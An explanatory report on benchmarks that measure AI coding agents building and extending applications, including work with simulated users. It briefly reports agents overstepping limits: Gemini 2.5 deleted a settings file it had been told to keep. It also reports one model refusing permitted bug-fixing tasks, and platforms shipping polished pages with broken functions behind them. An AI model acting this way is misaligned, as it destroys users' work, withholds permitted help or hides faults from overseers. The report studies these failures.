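The obvious remedy is for users to say what they don't want, and the evidence mostly supports this for limits on what an agent may touch. Naming the target cut the wrong-target rate from 75.1% to 9.6%, and AM-Bench's agents nearly always obeyed limits stated in the prompt. The request doesn't have to be technical. Ana can tell an agent to leave last year's expense file alone because she knows which file it is and why she wants to keep it.

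Security is different, and SusVibes partly tests the reply. Even in the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", but most working solutions were still insecure. They then gave stronger warnings to Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent. In one version, the agent first had to choose the likely dangers from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. In another, the prompt named the weakness that the hidden tests would check.

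| Warning | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness raised the number of secure solutions only from 22 to 28. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task, although most tasks have only one, and often missed the right one. It also broke some features it had previously built correctly and securely. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an agent preoccupied with security neglects what the feature is supposed to do.

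The warnings named only a type of weakness, so these results do not show that agents ignore precise limits. An instruction such as "take just as long to answer when an account has no password" might have worked much better on the Django task, but a user who could write it would already have found the flaw. The experiment also used a single model from 2025, and every version included a reminder, so it can't show how much the general reminder helped. Newer agents get a similar reminder in the Endor Labs tests, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure.

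The agent cannot get this information by asking Ana either, because she does not know how her site should prevent timing attacks. The agent has to know this itself, or someone other than Ana has to check its work.

Ji and colleagues recommend that a person approve each dangerous action. They also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, which suggests that this protection is weak. Someone who can't read the command has little basis for refusing it. They also suggest having the operating system block destructive commands, whatever the agent or the user intended. Such a block could save a live database, but it would not detect a password check that returns too quickly.

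## Building whole applications from a short description

SusVibes has an agent add one feature to an existing program, and AM-Bench usually has it produce a file or a report. A vibe coder more often starts with nothing and wants a whole application. The agent has to work out which parts the application needs, build them in a sensible order and make them work together. Several benchmarks test this by giving an agent a description and an almost empty folder, then trying out what it builds.

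### From one page of text to a score

The best known of these is Vibe Code Bench, which the evaluation company Vals AI released in November 2025. Each of its 100 tasks is to build a web application (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, *Vibe Code Bench*, 2026). Of these applications, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, and 45 are products that someone starting a business might build, such as a site for finding parking. The other 31 are internal company tools, such as one for approving purchases. One of the 100 is a bill-splitting app much like Ana's.

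GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and their tests, and two product managers edited them. Each application has between 6 and 23 tests, called workflows. A workflow is a series of steps a user might take, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. The 964 workflows contain 10,131 steps, an average of about 10.5 per workflow.

The agent works in a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness, with a terminal, a browser and practice versions of services for storing data, sending email and taking payments. It has up to five hours per application and cannot ask anyone questions. It must use a fixed set of technologies, including React for the pages and Supabase for accounts and data, because Tran and colleagues found that freely chosen designs varied too much to test consistently.

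A browser evaluator then starts the finished application and tests the workflows by clicking and typing, without looking at the code. The evaluator is an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its verdicts on single steps matched those of human testers about 86% of the time. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and an application that doesn't start scores zero. A model's score is its average over the 50 applications that Vals AI reserves for the final test.

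### A social network and one of its tests

One of the applications is Zeeter, a social network for short messages. In the description, guests can only read public posts and profiles, while members sign up with a username, an email address and a password. Members can write posts of up to 280 characters, edit or delete their own posts, follow one another, and like and comment on posts. A notifications page shows them who has followed them or liked or commented on their posts. They can search the feed by keyword or hashtag and sort it by newest or trending. The description doesn't mention databases or programming languages.

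Zeeter has ten workflows. The one for sorting has these steps:

1. Sign up as a first member.
2. Publish a post, P1.
3. Publish a second post, P2.
4. Sign out.
5. Sign up as a second member.
6. Find P1 and like it.
7. Sign out, and sign in again as the first member.
8. Sort the feed by Newest and check that P2 is above P1.
9. Sort the feed by Trending.
10. Check that P1 is now above P2.

The description doesn't define "Trending", so the agent has to infer that likes should count and that a single like should rank a post above a slightly newer one with none. Most people who have used a social network would expect something similar, so this is an implied requirement, and a fairly easy one.

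The 90% rule makes it even easier. A ten-step workflow passes if nine steps succeed, so an agent could add a Trending button that sorts posts exactly as Newest does, fail only the last step and still pass. Workflows with fewer than ten steps allow no failures.

### Complete prompts under the name of vibe coding

Before finalizing the tests, the product managers checked line by line that each description covered everything its workflows tested. A language model then searched for remaining mismatches, and people corrected them. Every tested feature had to be in the description or, in a qualified engineer's judgment, clearly follow from it. Krishnan (2025) explains in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that the aim was for developers working independently to each be able to build an application that passes every test. The prompts are therefore longer than what people typically type into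 a vibe-coding tool, though much shorter than a professional requirements document.

So Vibe Code Bench mostly uses high-level but complete prompts, which test planning and coding more than interpretation.

The audit was not perfect. Zeeter's description limits posts to 280 characters, and one workflow tests this by trying to publish a post of 281. To pass, the application must refuse the post and show a message saying that it is too long. Many websites enforce such a limit with a text box that stops accepting characters, which is an equally reasonable reading of the description. That design would probably fail the check, and because the workflow has only six steps, one failure is enough to fail it. The workflow for guests allows more than one design. When a guest tries to like a post, the application may either block the action or ask the guest to sign in.

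Along with the description, Vals AI gives the agent several pages of technical instructions that name the technologies, lay out the folders, explain how to connect the services and require the agent to test the application before submitting it. No hobbyist would write these instructions, but commercial app builders add similar ones without showing them to the user, and Krishnan's team borrowed from advice published by one of them, Lovable. The instructions limit what the benchmark can show about planning because they supply much of the design, and choosing a design that will still work when the application grows is one of the harder parts of the job.

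Two related benchmarks differ in how much their prompts specify. In FeatBench, from 2025, an agent adds a feature to an existing project. The prompts describe the feature in plain language without code or hints about where it belongs, but the agent can learn a good deal by reading the project. In ProjDevBench, from 2026, the agent builds a complete project from a set of requirements, and an automatic judge like those in programming contests grades the result. Such a judge compares outputs exactly, so the requirements have to settle details that Vibe Code Bench leaves to the agent.

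### From 62% to 94% in eight months

When Tran and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score of 16 models on Vibe Code Bench, at 61.8%. The scores were far more spread out than on older tests. MiniMax M2.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 percentage points on SWE-bench, but by 42.7 points on Vibe Code Bench.

Most of that room for improvement has gone. The running leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on 11 November with 93.8%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had dropped to 63rd. These are some of the entries, all in OpenHands:

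| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 | 37 min |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.4% | $6.07 | 35 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | $38.51 | 39 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.7% | $0.41 | 15 min |
| Muse Ember | 83.7% | $0.05 | 3 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 min |
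| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% | $2.20 | 51 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4% | $1.31 | 13 min |

Muse Ember now builds a better application for five cents than any model in the March paper built at any price. Testing each application costs $10 to $20.

The harness also affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands but 58.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, where it worked for 12 minutes instead of 32. Vals AI developed its instructions by correcting for failures it saw in OpenHands, which may have given that harness an advantage.

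The 93.8% score is an average over workflows, each of which may contain a failed step, so it also doesn't mean that 93.8% of the applications work. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test, and that even Fable 5.2 produces a few that fail most of them.

### Features left out

Tran and colleagues classified the failed workflows in applications that had started successfully, across all 16 models.

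| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A feature in the description was missing | 46.7% |
| Signing up, logging in or getting the right role did not work | 20.4% |
| The application blocked an action it should have allowed | 14.8% |
| Something did not appear, or a page could not be reached | 6.0% |
| The application stored or processed data wrongly | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The most common failure was that agents hadn't built a feature at all. When they did build one, they usually got its logic right, and very few failures came from wrong data. The audit makes it unlikely that ambiguity explains many of the omissions, since the agent had nearly always read a sentence asking for the missing feature.

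Few of the failures can be explained by a lack of time. The five best models finished in 21 to 83 minutes on average, and they were allowed 300. Grok 4.1 Fast, which came last with 1.2%, stopped after nine minutes. Vals AI found in the logs that agents commonly gave up early or forgot important parts of the instructions. An agent would have had hours left to check its work against the description and add what was missing.

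Missing features suggest poor planning, but they can have other causes. The agent may never have listed a feature, may have postponed it and forgotten, or may have tried to build it and given up. The classification describes only the finished application, so it can't separate these cases. *SWE-WebDevBench* provides evidence for the first. It tested six app-building platforms and found that they reduced detailed business requirements to oversimplified technical plans before building anything. Some also produced polished pages with missing or broken functionality behind them. The test covered only 18 combinations of platform and type of business, so it shows that requirements can be lost during planning but not how often this happens.

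Agents did worse on applications that needed both email and payments. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on the 37 applications that needed no outside service and 30% on the seven that needed both, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64% and 42%. A payment has to update the customer's account and trigger the right message, so the agent must keep three systems consistent. But applications that take payments probably also have more features, and seven is a small sample.

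### Early mistakes and all-or-nothing results

Krishnan reports that agents' early decisions often determined how well they did. An agent might choose a set of libraries or a folder structure that caused errors hours later. The better models noticed and adapted, while the weaker ones either let the errors accumulate until they gave up or kept starting over. Gemini 2.5 tended to delete everything in the workspace, including a settings file it had been instructed to keep. GPT-5 sometimes ran a command that never finished and waited for it until its five hours were up.

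Some of these mistakes could ruin an otherwise good application. The pages run in the user's browser and need the database's address. With the required technologies, the agent has to supply that address when it builds the pages. If it supplies the address only when the application starts, the pages load but can't fetch or save anything. According to Vals AI, the best models worked this out, while weaker ones spent many turns on it or never solved it.

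These observations come from reading logs of models from 2025, not from a count. The distribution of scores supports them, however. Among applications by the five best models in the March paper, 12.8% scored zero and 8.8% scored 100%. On average, those models passed 55.6% of workflows, and an application in the final test has about nine. If each workflow passed or failed independently, the share of applications scoring zero would be

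(1 − 0.556)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

or fewer than one in a thousand, and the share scoring 100% would be

0.556⁹ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The real shares were roughly one in eight and one in eleven.

Some applications are harder than others, which would produce more extreme scores even if failures were independent. On the eight hardest applications, the same five models passed about 17% of workflows. Allowing for three levels of difficulty raises the expected share of zeros to about 3%, still far below the observed 12.8%. Most of the zeros therefore seem to come from faults that break many workflows at once. For example, all ten Zeeter workflows begin by creating an account, so an application with a broken sign-up form scores zero even if everything else works.

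The five worst models scored zero on 73.2% of their applications, and 14.0% of them failed to start. Tran and colleagues conclude that better models improve the average mainly by avoiding complete failures, rather than by getting a little further on every application. With a model that scores 60%, Ana might therefore get a nearly finished site or one that she can't log into, rather than reliably getting 60% of what she asked for.

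### Whether agents benefit from testing their own work

An agent can catch a broken sign-up form by opening the application and trying to sign up. Across the 16 models, Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) between accuracy and the number of browser calls a model made per application while building. The correlation was the same after they adjusted for how long each model had worked, so it doesn't just reflect longer sessions. The number of code edits had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.09.

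Krishnan had noticed something similar a few months earlier. Models from the Chinese developers of Qwen and GLM did better than Gemini 2.5 and the Grok models, mainly because they tested their work before submitting it.

Testing plausibly improves success, but a correlation across 16 models is weak evidence that it does. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. A more capable model may simply be better both at writing code and at following the instruction to test it, which every model received. Success could also lead to more testing, because an agent can't test its application in the browser if the application won't start. Agents could also use the browser to look up documentation, so not every browser call was a test.

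Tran and colleagues also use self-testing to explain why GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% and the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex only 37.9%. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application, against 9.4 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and fewer of its applications scored zero. Comparing two related models removes some other differences, but GPT-5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting. In a separate test on 20 applications, more reasoning raised the GPT model's score.

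An experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without the chance to test. Tran and colleagues came closest to this by turning off some models' ability to see images. The models could still use the browser, but judging a page became much harder. On 20 applications, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse without vision, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well. Seeing the application evidently helps some agents, although vision has uses besides testing.

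More browser testing did not consistently go with higher scores in *Partial Routing* (2026), which compares ways for a lead model to share work with other models. It uses 15 applications from ViBench, another whole-application benchmark. The lead model working alone scored 74.3 and opened a browser in three of the 15 builds. The best arrangement scored 88.1, and its lead model opened a browser in only one. Another arrangement scored 87.9, with browser tests in nine. The best arrangement's lead model still spent over half its steps on some kind of checking, so the results don't suggest that checking is useless, only that counting browser calls is a poor way to measure it.

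### Adding features to an agent's own code

A vibe coder rarely stops at the first version. Someone who gets a working bill-splitting site might then ask for reminders, receipts and support for a second group of friends. Each time, the agent has to extend code that it wrote earlier and that no person has read.

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this as well as building from scratch. Most of the researchers work at Replit, which sells a vibe-coding agent, or at Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit. They based the tasks on 15 applications built by Replit's customers. For each one, they wrote plain-English requirements with no technical constraints, and test plans that follow what a user would do (Vaezipoor, *Vibe Check*). The plans include booking an appointment at a barber's and playing a round of the party game Mafia.

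ViBench's main measure, pass@1, is stricter than Vibe Code Bench's because it counts only fully correct builds. A build with one failed feature scores the same as a build with ten. Claude Opus 4.6 led the nine models with 46%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 42%. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) exceeded 12%, and some failed completely in up to 40% of cases.

The agents did better at adding features to a sound reference version of the application than at building one from scratch. The reference version already contained a working design, so the agents had fewer decisions to make and an example to follow. Vaezipoor, by contrast, describes adding a feature as inherently harder than starting from scratch, because the agent must first understand the existing code.

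When the models had to extend their own applications instead, seven of the nine did worse, and complete failures rose sharply. Part of this decline is expected, because some of the first versions already contain faults. Suppose an agent builds a fully correct first version half the time and adds a feature correctly to sound code 60% of the time. If it never repairs its old mistakes, the extended application will be fully correct only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, even if the agent's code is no harder to extend than anyone else's. The published results don't show how much of the decline comes from inherited faults and how much from code that is difficult to build on. The distinction hardly matters to a vibe coder, who has only the agent's own code to work with.

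These scores also became outdated quickly. By May 2026, according to Vaezipoor, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of tasks on ViBench's public leaderboard and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. Those figures cover 24 applications instead of 15 and include only tasks that involve building from scratch, so the improvement over the earlier 46% is probably smaller than it appears.

Replit has a commercial interest in these results because it gains if customers believe that agents can build whole products and are improving fast. It runs ViBench about ten times a week to decide on changes to its own product, and Georgian led a $400 million investment in the company in March 2026. The published scores compare other companies' models, so Replit has no obvious reason to favour one of them. Few organisations have such good evidence of what vibe coders ask for.

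### When everything has to work

Replit's next benchmark, described in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), has larger applications and many more requests. An agent builds 17 web products modelled on widely used software. It receives 241 feature requests, about 14 per product, so nearly all of its work is extending its own code. A browser evaluator tests each product only when it is finished, using 544 test plans across all the products. A build must pass all of its test plans to count as a pass.

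The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. No open-weight model produced a fully working build.

Those two figures are less contradictory than they look, because small failure rates multiply, as they did over the five requirements of a SWE-Clar task. The products have 544 ÷ 17 = 32 test plans each on average. If each plan has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all 32 pass is

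0.98³² ≈ 0.52

| Chance that each plan passes | Chance that all 32 pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Replit has made public, while the cost per build fell by more than half. By the same arithmetic, if failures were independent, going from passing about 90% of test plans to passing 98% would be enough to produce that jump. A large rise in finished products can therefore come from a much smaller rise in the share of features that work.

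The best observed rate, 65%, is higher than the 52% expected if failures were independent, which suggests that failures cluster in some builds. If 2% of plans fail, a build has 0.64 failed plans on average. If 65% of builds have none, the other 35% must average about 1.8 each, compared with 1.3 if failures were independent.

That evidence is much weaker than Vibe Code Bench's. The 98% and the 65% may not belong to the same model. A true rate of 98.4% would round to 98%, and the expected share of perfect builds would then be 60% even without clustering. The products may also have unequal numbers of plans, which would raise that share a little further. Clustering is still likely, since a product's features share its accounts and database, but ViBench 2.0's headline figures alone don't establish it.

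Whether all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh depends on who is using the agent. A product with one broken feature out of 32 still saves a programmer a great deal of work, but a vibe coder can't repair the code and may not discover the fault until a customer does. In practice, though, a vibe coder would have tried the product after many of the 14 requests and reported whatever was broken, while ViBench 2.0 tests it only at the end.

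## Tests with a simulated user

Evaluators use a simulated user to give the agent feedback while it works. In the experiments on asking questions, this user mostly supplied missing details, but in the tests below it can take part in the whole job. Some versions inspect the agent's work and ask for changes.

A test of this kind for Ana's bill-splitting page would have five steps:

1. The evaluator prepares a reference specification with all fifteen or so requirements, and hidden tests to match.
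2. A language model condenses the specification into a short opening request, such as "Add bill splitting so my friends and I can settle up."
3. A second language model plays Ana. Its instructions contain the rest of the specification, including the rule that a couple counts as two people.
4. Rules limit what it may reveal and when. It might mention couples only if the agent asks, or only after the agent has built a page that charges Cleo and Dan a single share.
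5. When the conversation ends, the hidden tests check the page against the whole specification.

The rules in the fourth step are the hard part. A language model left to improvise might invent a requirement, recite the whole specification in its first reply or give away the solution. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) therefore fixes every later requirement, and the criteria for accepting it, before the conversation starts. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) has another model check each simulated message and return unsuitable ones for rewriting, though it tries this on only 11 tasks.

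### A user who only answers questions

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) has some of the strictest rules. Agents build 480 complete programs from vague requests, 40 in each of 12 programming languages.

Each task starts from an open-source project that passes all its tests. An AI agent converts those tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs, which can be used to check a program written in any language. The agent also writes a full requirements document, averaging about 6,800 tokens. A language model then cuts this document down to a request of about 280 tokens, written as if by a non-technical manager.

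The agent may ask the simulated user up to 16 questions. For each omitted detail, the evaluators have stored an answer and some phrases that should trigger it. The simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, matches the agent's question to these records and passes on at most three answers at a time. If nothing matches, it gives a fixed reply. It never receives the original code, the hidden tests or the project's name, so it cannot leak them.

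These rules make the test repeatable but the simulated user rather odd. A non-technical manager makes the request, but a "Strict Tech Lead" answers the questions and is told to give out information "grudgingly, like squeezing toothpaste". The simulated user can therefore specify exact interfaces but never looks at the program, whereas Ana would look at the program but couldn't specify its interfaces.

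The main measure is the share of test cases that the finished program passes. These include public cases, which are examples the agent can obtain by asking, and enhanced cases, which are new and test boundary values and unusual inputs. Peng and colleagues also record what share of the omitted details the agent's questions uncovered.

| Model | All cases | Public cases | Enhanced cases | Omitted details uncovered |
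|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 37.0% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 36.8% | 23.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 29.0% | 19.4% | 57.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 44.3% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that agents usually reproduce visible behaviour but struggle with hidden constraints and boundary cases. Every model did better on the public cases than on the enhanced ones, but "usually" overstates the result, since even the best model failed about half of the public cases. No model produced more than 13 programs, out of 480, that passed every case.

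In a test on 50 of the smaller projects, the opening request included every stored answer, so agents had no need to ask about omitted details. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original requirements document, which suggests that a list of separate answers is harder to work from than a coherent description. Allowing more questions didn't reliably help. When GLM-5.1 could ask 24 questions instead of 16, it uncovered more details, but its score fell from 37.4% to 34.4%.

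Placing the public examples in the workspace as ready-to-run files had a much larger effect, raising GLM-5.1's score from 37.4% to 61.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent being able to run the examples and correct mistakes immediately, since it could have obtained the same examples by asking. But it may not have asked for all of them, so some of the gain could come from having more information.

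### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT*, from June 2026, plays the expert nitpicker, a type of user common in recorded sessions. It opens with a brief request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once the agent has written some code, the simulated user reads the changes and, without waiting for questions, asks for one correction at a time until the work matches the specification. It doesn't know what the hidden tests check. If the agent asks about something the specification leaves open, the simulated user replies with something like "your call".

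The 75 tasks come from three benchmarks that normally give complete instructions, so agents could attempt each task both with those instructions and with a simulated user, under the same final checks.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with gradual instructions | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
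| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two best models succeeded about half as often, and failing to find out what the user wanted was not the main reason. A language model judged that, by the end of the conversation, the code from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed over 90% of the goals on average. Another model labelled the causes of failure in 287 runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings about 14%.

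In one case of forgetting, the task involved programs that take turns reading messages from a queue. The user asked that a program be notified when it lost its turn, and separately asked for a command to give another program the turn. The agent built the command but didn't apply the notification requirement to it, so the program that lost its turn wasn't notified.

About 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so the benchmark was at fault for those failures. For example, a hidden test required a function that checked book cover addresses to work without a list of permitted sites, but nobody had told the agent this. Agents could also miss requirements by stopping early. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had raised the rest.

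These labels don't fully explain the drop, because they cover only the gradual version. Agents failed about half or more of the tasks even with full instructions, and bugs presumably caused many of those failures too. Forgetting is a more likely cause of the drop than bugs, since a correction may be many messages back, while a complete specification is all in one place.

Slow disclosure seems to explain only a small part of the fall from around 50%. With a plainer simulated user that gave the requirements readily, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29% of the tasks, compared with 25% and 23% when the model simulating that user played the nitpicker instead. The plainer user may have lost details when restating the specification, or the routine of plans, commits and reviews may have hindered the agents. With 75 tasks per run, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

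A conversation can also make a task easier, because the agent can correct its mistakes. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn. GPT-6 Astra had solved 12.5% of the tasks after one turn and 81.9% after eight. Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn with 31.9% but finished behind at 76.4%, although it refused some tasks, which counted as failures. *UserSWE*'s simulated user chooses its next complaint partly from the test results, so its feedback is better informed than that of the nitpicker, who can only read the code. The two benchmarks therefore don't conflict, but they show that agents' results depend heavily on what the simulated user can see.

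### Users rebuilt from recordings

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the 109 tasks in *SWE-Together* from public recordings of real developers working with coding agents. They kept fewer than 1% of the 11,260 sessions they started with, because each task needed a recoverable starting version of the code, a clear goal and a result that could be checked without outside services.

The simulated user has a record of what the developer wanted and what prompted each message. It can't simply resend the developer's messages, because they may not fit what a new agent does. For example, a complaint about saving changes too early would make no sense to an agent that had waited. After every turn by the agent, the simulated user decides whether to send a message, and by default it sends none.

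The final check also differs in that a language model inspects the finished code, using test results as evidence, and judges which of a fixed list of weighted goals the code meets. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1. The solutions from the original sessions passed only 78% of the time, partly because some goals concern conduct, such as explaining the cause of a bug, and can't be judged from finished code.

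The researchers measured how much help an agent needed by counting each of the simulated user's corrections as one point and each hint that something might be wrong as a fifth of a point.

| Model | Tasks solved (pass@1) | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
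| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. Some negative correlation is almost inevitable in this test, because the same mistakes that prompt corrections also cause failures. The correlation also depends mainly on the models at the top and bottom. In the middle, the two GLM models needed slightly fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks. The number of corrections is still worth reporting, since a vibe coder has to write each one.

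*VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, uses recorded sessions instead of a simulated user. It turns sessions in which an agent failed into separate one-message tasks that keep the human's corrections. The benchmark also has 109 tasks, from two backend projects. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored highest at 20.87%, ranging from 36.11% on bug repair to 2.56% on building from scratch. The corrections are authentic, but a one-message task cannot test how an agent would respond to the user's next message.

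### How closely simulated users match real ones

In November 2026, *SWE-WhatIf* compared four designs of simulated user with the real users in 89 recorded sessions, 65 of which SWE-Together had also used. One design received only the user's goals. Two others came from SWE-Interact and SWE-Together. The fourth was new, and tracked what the user wanted, how they judged the work and what had led them to raise each point. All four ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

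At each point where the real user had replied, the simulated user wrote its own reply, and a language model rated how similar the two were on a scale from 0 to 100. The goals-only design scored 26, SWE-Interact's 35, SWE-Together's 51 and the new one 53. A real user wouldn't write exactly the same replies twice, so 100 isn't a realistic target. But SWE-Together's instructions include the user's later messages word for word, so 51 seems low.

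The researchers also replayed whole sessions with new agents and had a language model look for four kinds of error. The table gives the share of replays in which each kind occurred at least once.

| Simulated user | Asked for something too early | Asked for work the real user never wanted | Let the agent continue when the real user stepped in, or kept going after the real user stopped | Left out a request that still applied |
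|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 78% | 64% | 2% | 19% |
| SWE-Interact | 53% | 70% | 3% | 24% |
| SWE-Together | 13% | 45% | 96% | 35% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33% | 52% | 6% | 21% |

SWE-Interact's simulated user was too demanding and often asked to see changes or have checks repeated. SWE-Together's was too passive because it had no suitable message when the new agent did something unexpected. The comparison may exaggerate both faults, because SWE-Interact's user could not inspect the code as it normally would, and SWE-Together's had to reply after every turn, although it normally stays silent by default.

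To see whether such errors affect scores, the researchers replayed each session with two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. Each replay's score was

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the percentage of goals met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. For example, if an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real user sent five, it scores 80 × 6/8 = 60.

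The agent that avoids the mistakes should usually win. With SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, it won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the other three, it won between 51% and 56%, which is not reliably different from chance. A benchmark built on one of those three could therefore miss a difference that real users had complained about.

### Sounding real and acting real

Wu, Zhao and colleagues had judged their simulated user more favourably. They showed four annotators pairs of conversations, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The annotators chose the simulated conversation in 46% of 312 judgments. The 95% confidence interval, from 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart.

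*SWE-WhatIf* ran a similar test with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. On whole sessions, the judge's choices between the real user and SWE-Together's simulated user differed from the 50% expected by chance by 47.8 points. The maximum difference is 50 points, so the judge separated the two almost perfectly. The difference was 24.7 points for SWE-WhatIf's own simulated user.

Differences between the two tests could explain much of this gap. A language model may notice patterns in long transcripts that people overlook. The sessions also differed. The agent in SWE-WhatIf's test was deliberately repeating mistakes, so a simulated user that kept telling it to carry on would have been easy to spot.

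Even if the annotators were right, their result would be little evidence that the scores are fair. They judged whether a conversation looked real, but a fair score requires the simulated user to raise the same points the real person would have raised with this agent. A simulated user that reuses a developer's own messages can sound entirely human and still send them at the wrong moment.

People may be better judges of their own behaviour. SWE-WhatIf also asked 16 users of coding agents to read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulated version kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

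### How the choice of user changes the scores

Changing the model that plays the user can change which agent ranks first. In SWE-Interact, when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT-5.5 solved 25% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23%. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 led with 31% to GPT-5.5's 24%. Scores also varied in ICAE-Bench, even though it uses stored answers. GLM-5.1 scored between 27% and 41% depending on which of three models matched questions to the same answers, and it scored lowest with the model that revealed the most details.

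How clearly and correctly the user describes a problem can also affect the results. Wu, Luo and colleagues analysed sessions from a commercial coding assistant and found that only 19% of the sessions involving code changes began with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. Fewer than 1% remained clear and correct for five turns in a row. They then compared a simulated user who was always clear and correct with one whose messages varied as real users' do. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards solving a task in fewer turns, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66 with the ideal user and 0.58 with the realistic one. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.02 lower with the realistic user, and Kimi K3 scored slightly higher.

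Studies outside coding also show that these errors do not cancel out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools to help a user, and found that the simulated users inflated agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the benchmark's retail tasks, simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. No single correction would therefore convert simulated scores into real ones.

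A more faithful simulated user might produce better rankings. SWE-WhatIf ranked five recent models and compared its order with that of Agent Arena, which uses real people's coding sessions. The agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's ranking. Five models make only ten pairs, and SWE-WhatIf put nine of them in the same order as Agent Arena while SWE-Together put eight, so the difference is a single pair, which is weak evidence that either design is better.

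The best agent also depended on how detailed the user's opening request was. On the 26 tasks with detailed requests, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of the five agents and Claude Opus 5.5 third. On the 32 with brief requests, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Sol third. The groups are small and each model ran each task only once, so the exact order could easily change. But vibe coders usually write brief requests, and a ranking based mostly on detailed ones could lead them to choose the wrong agent.

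## What recorded sessions with real developers show

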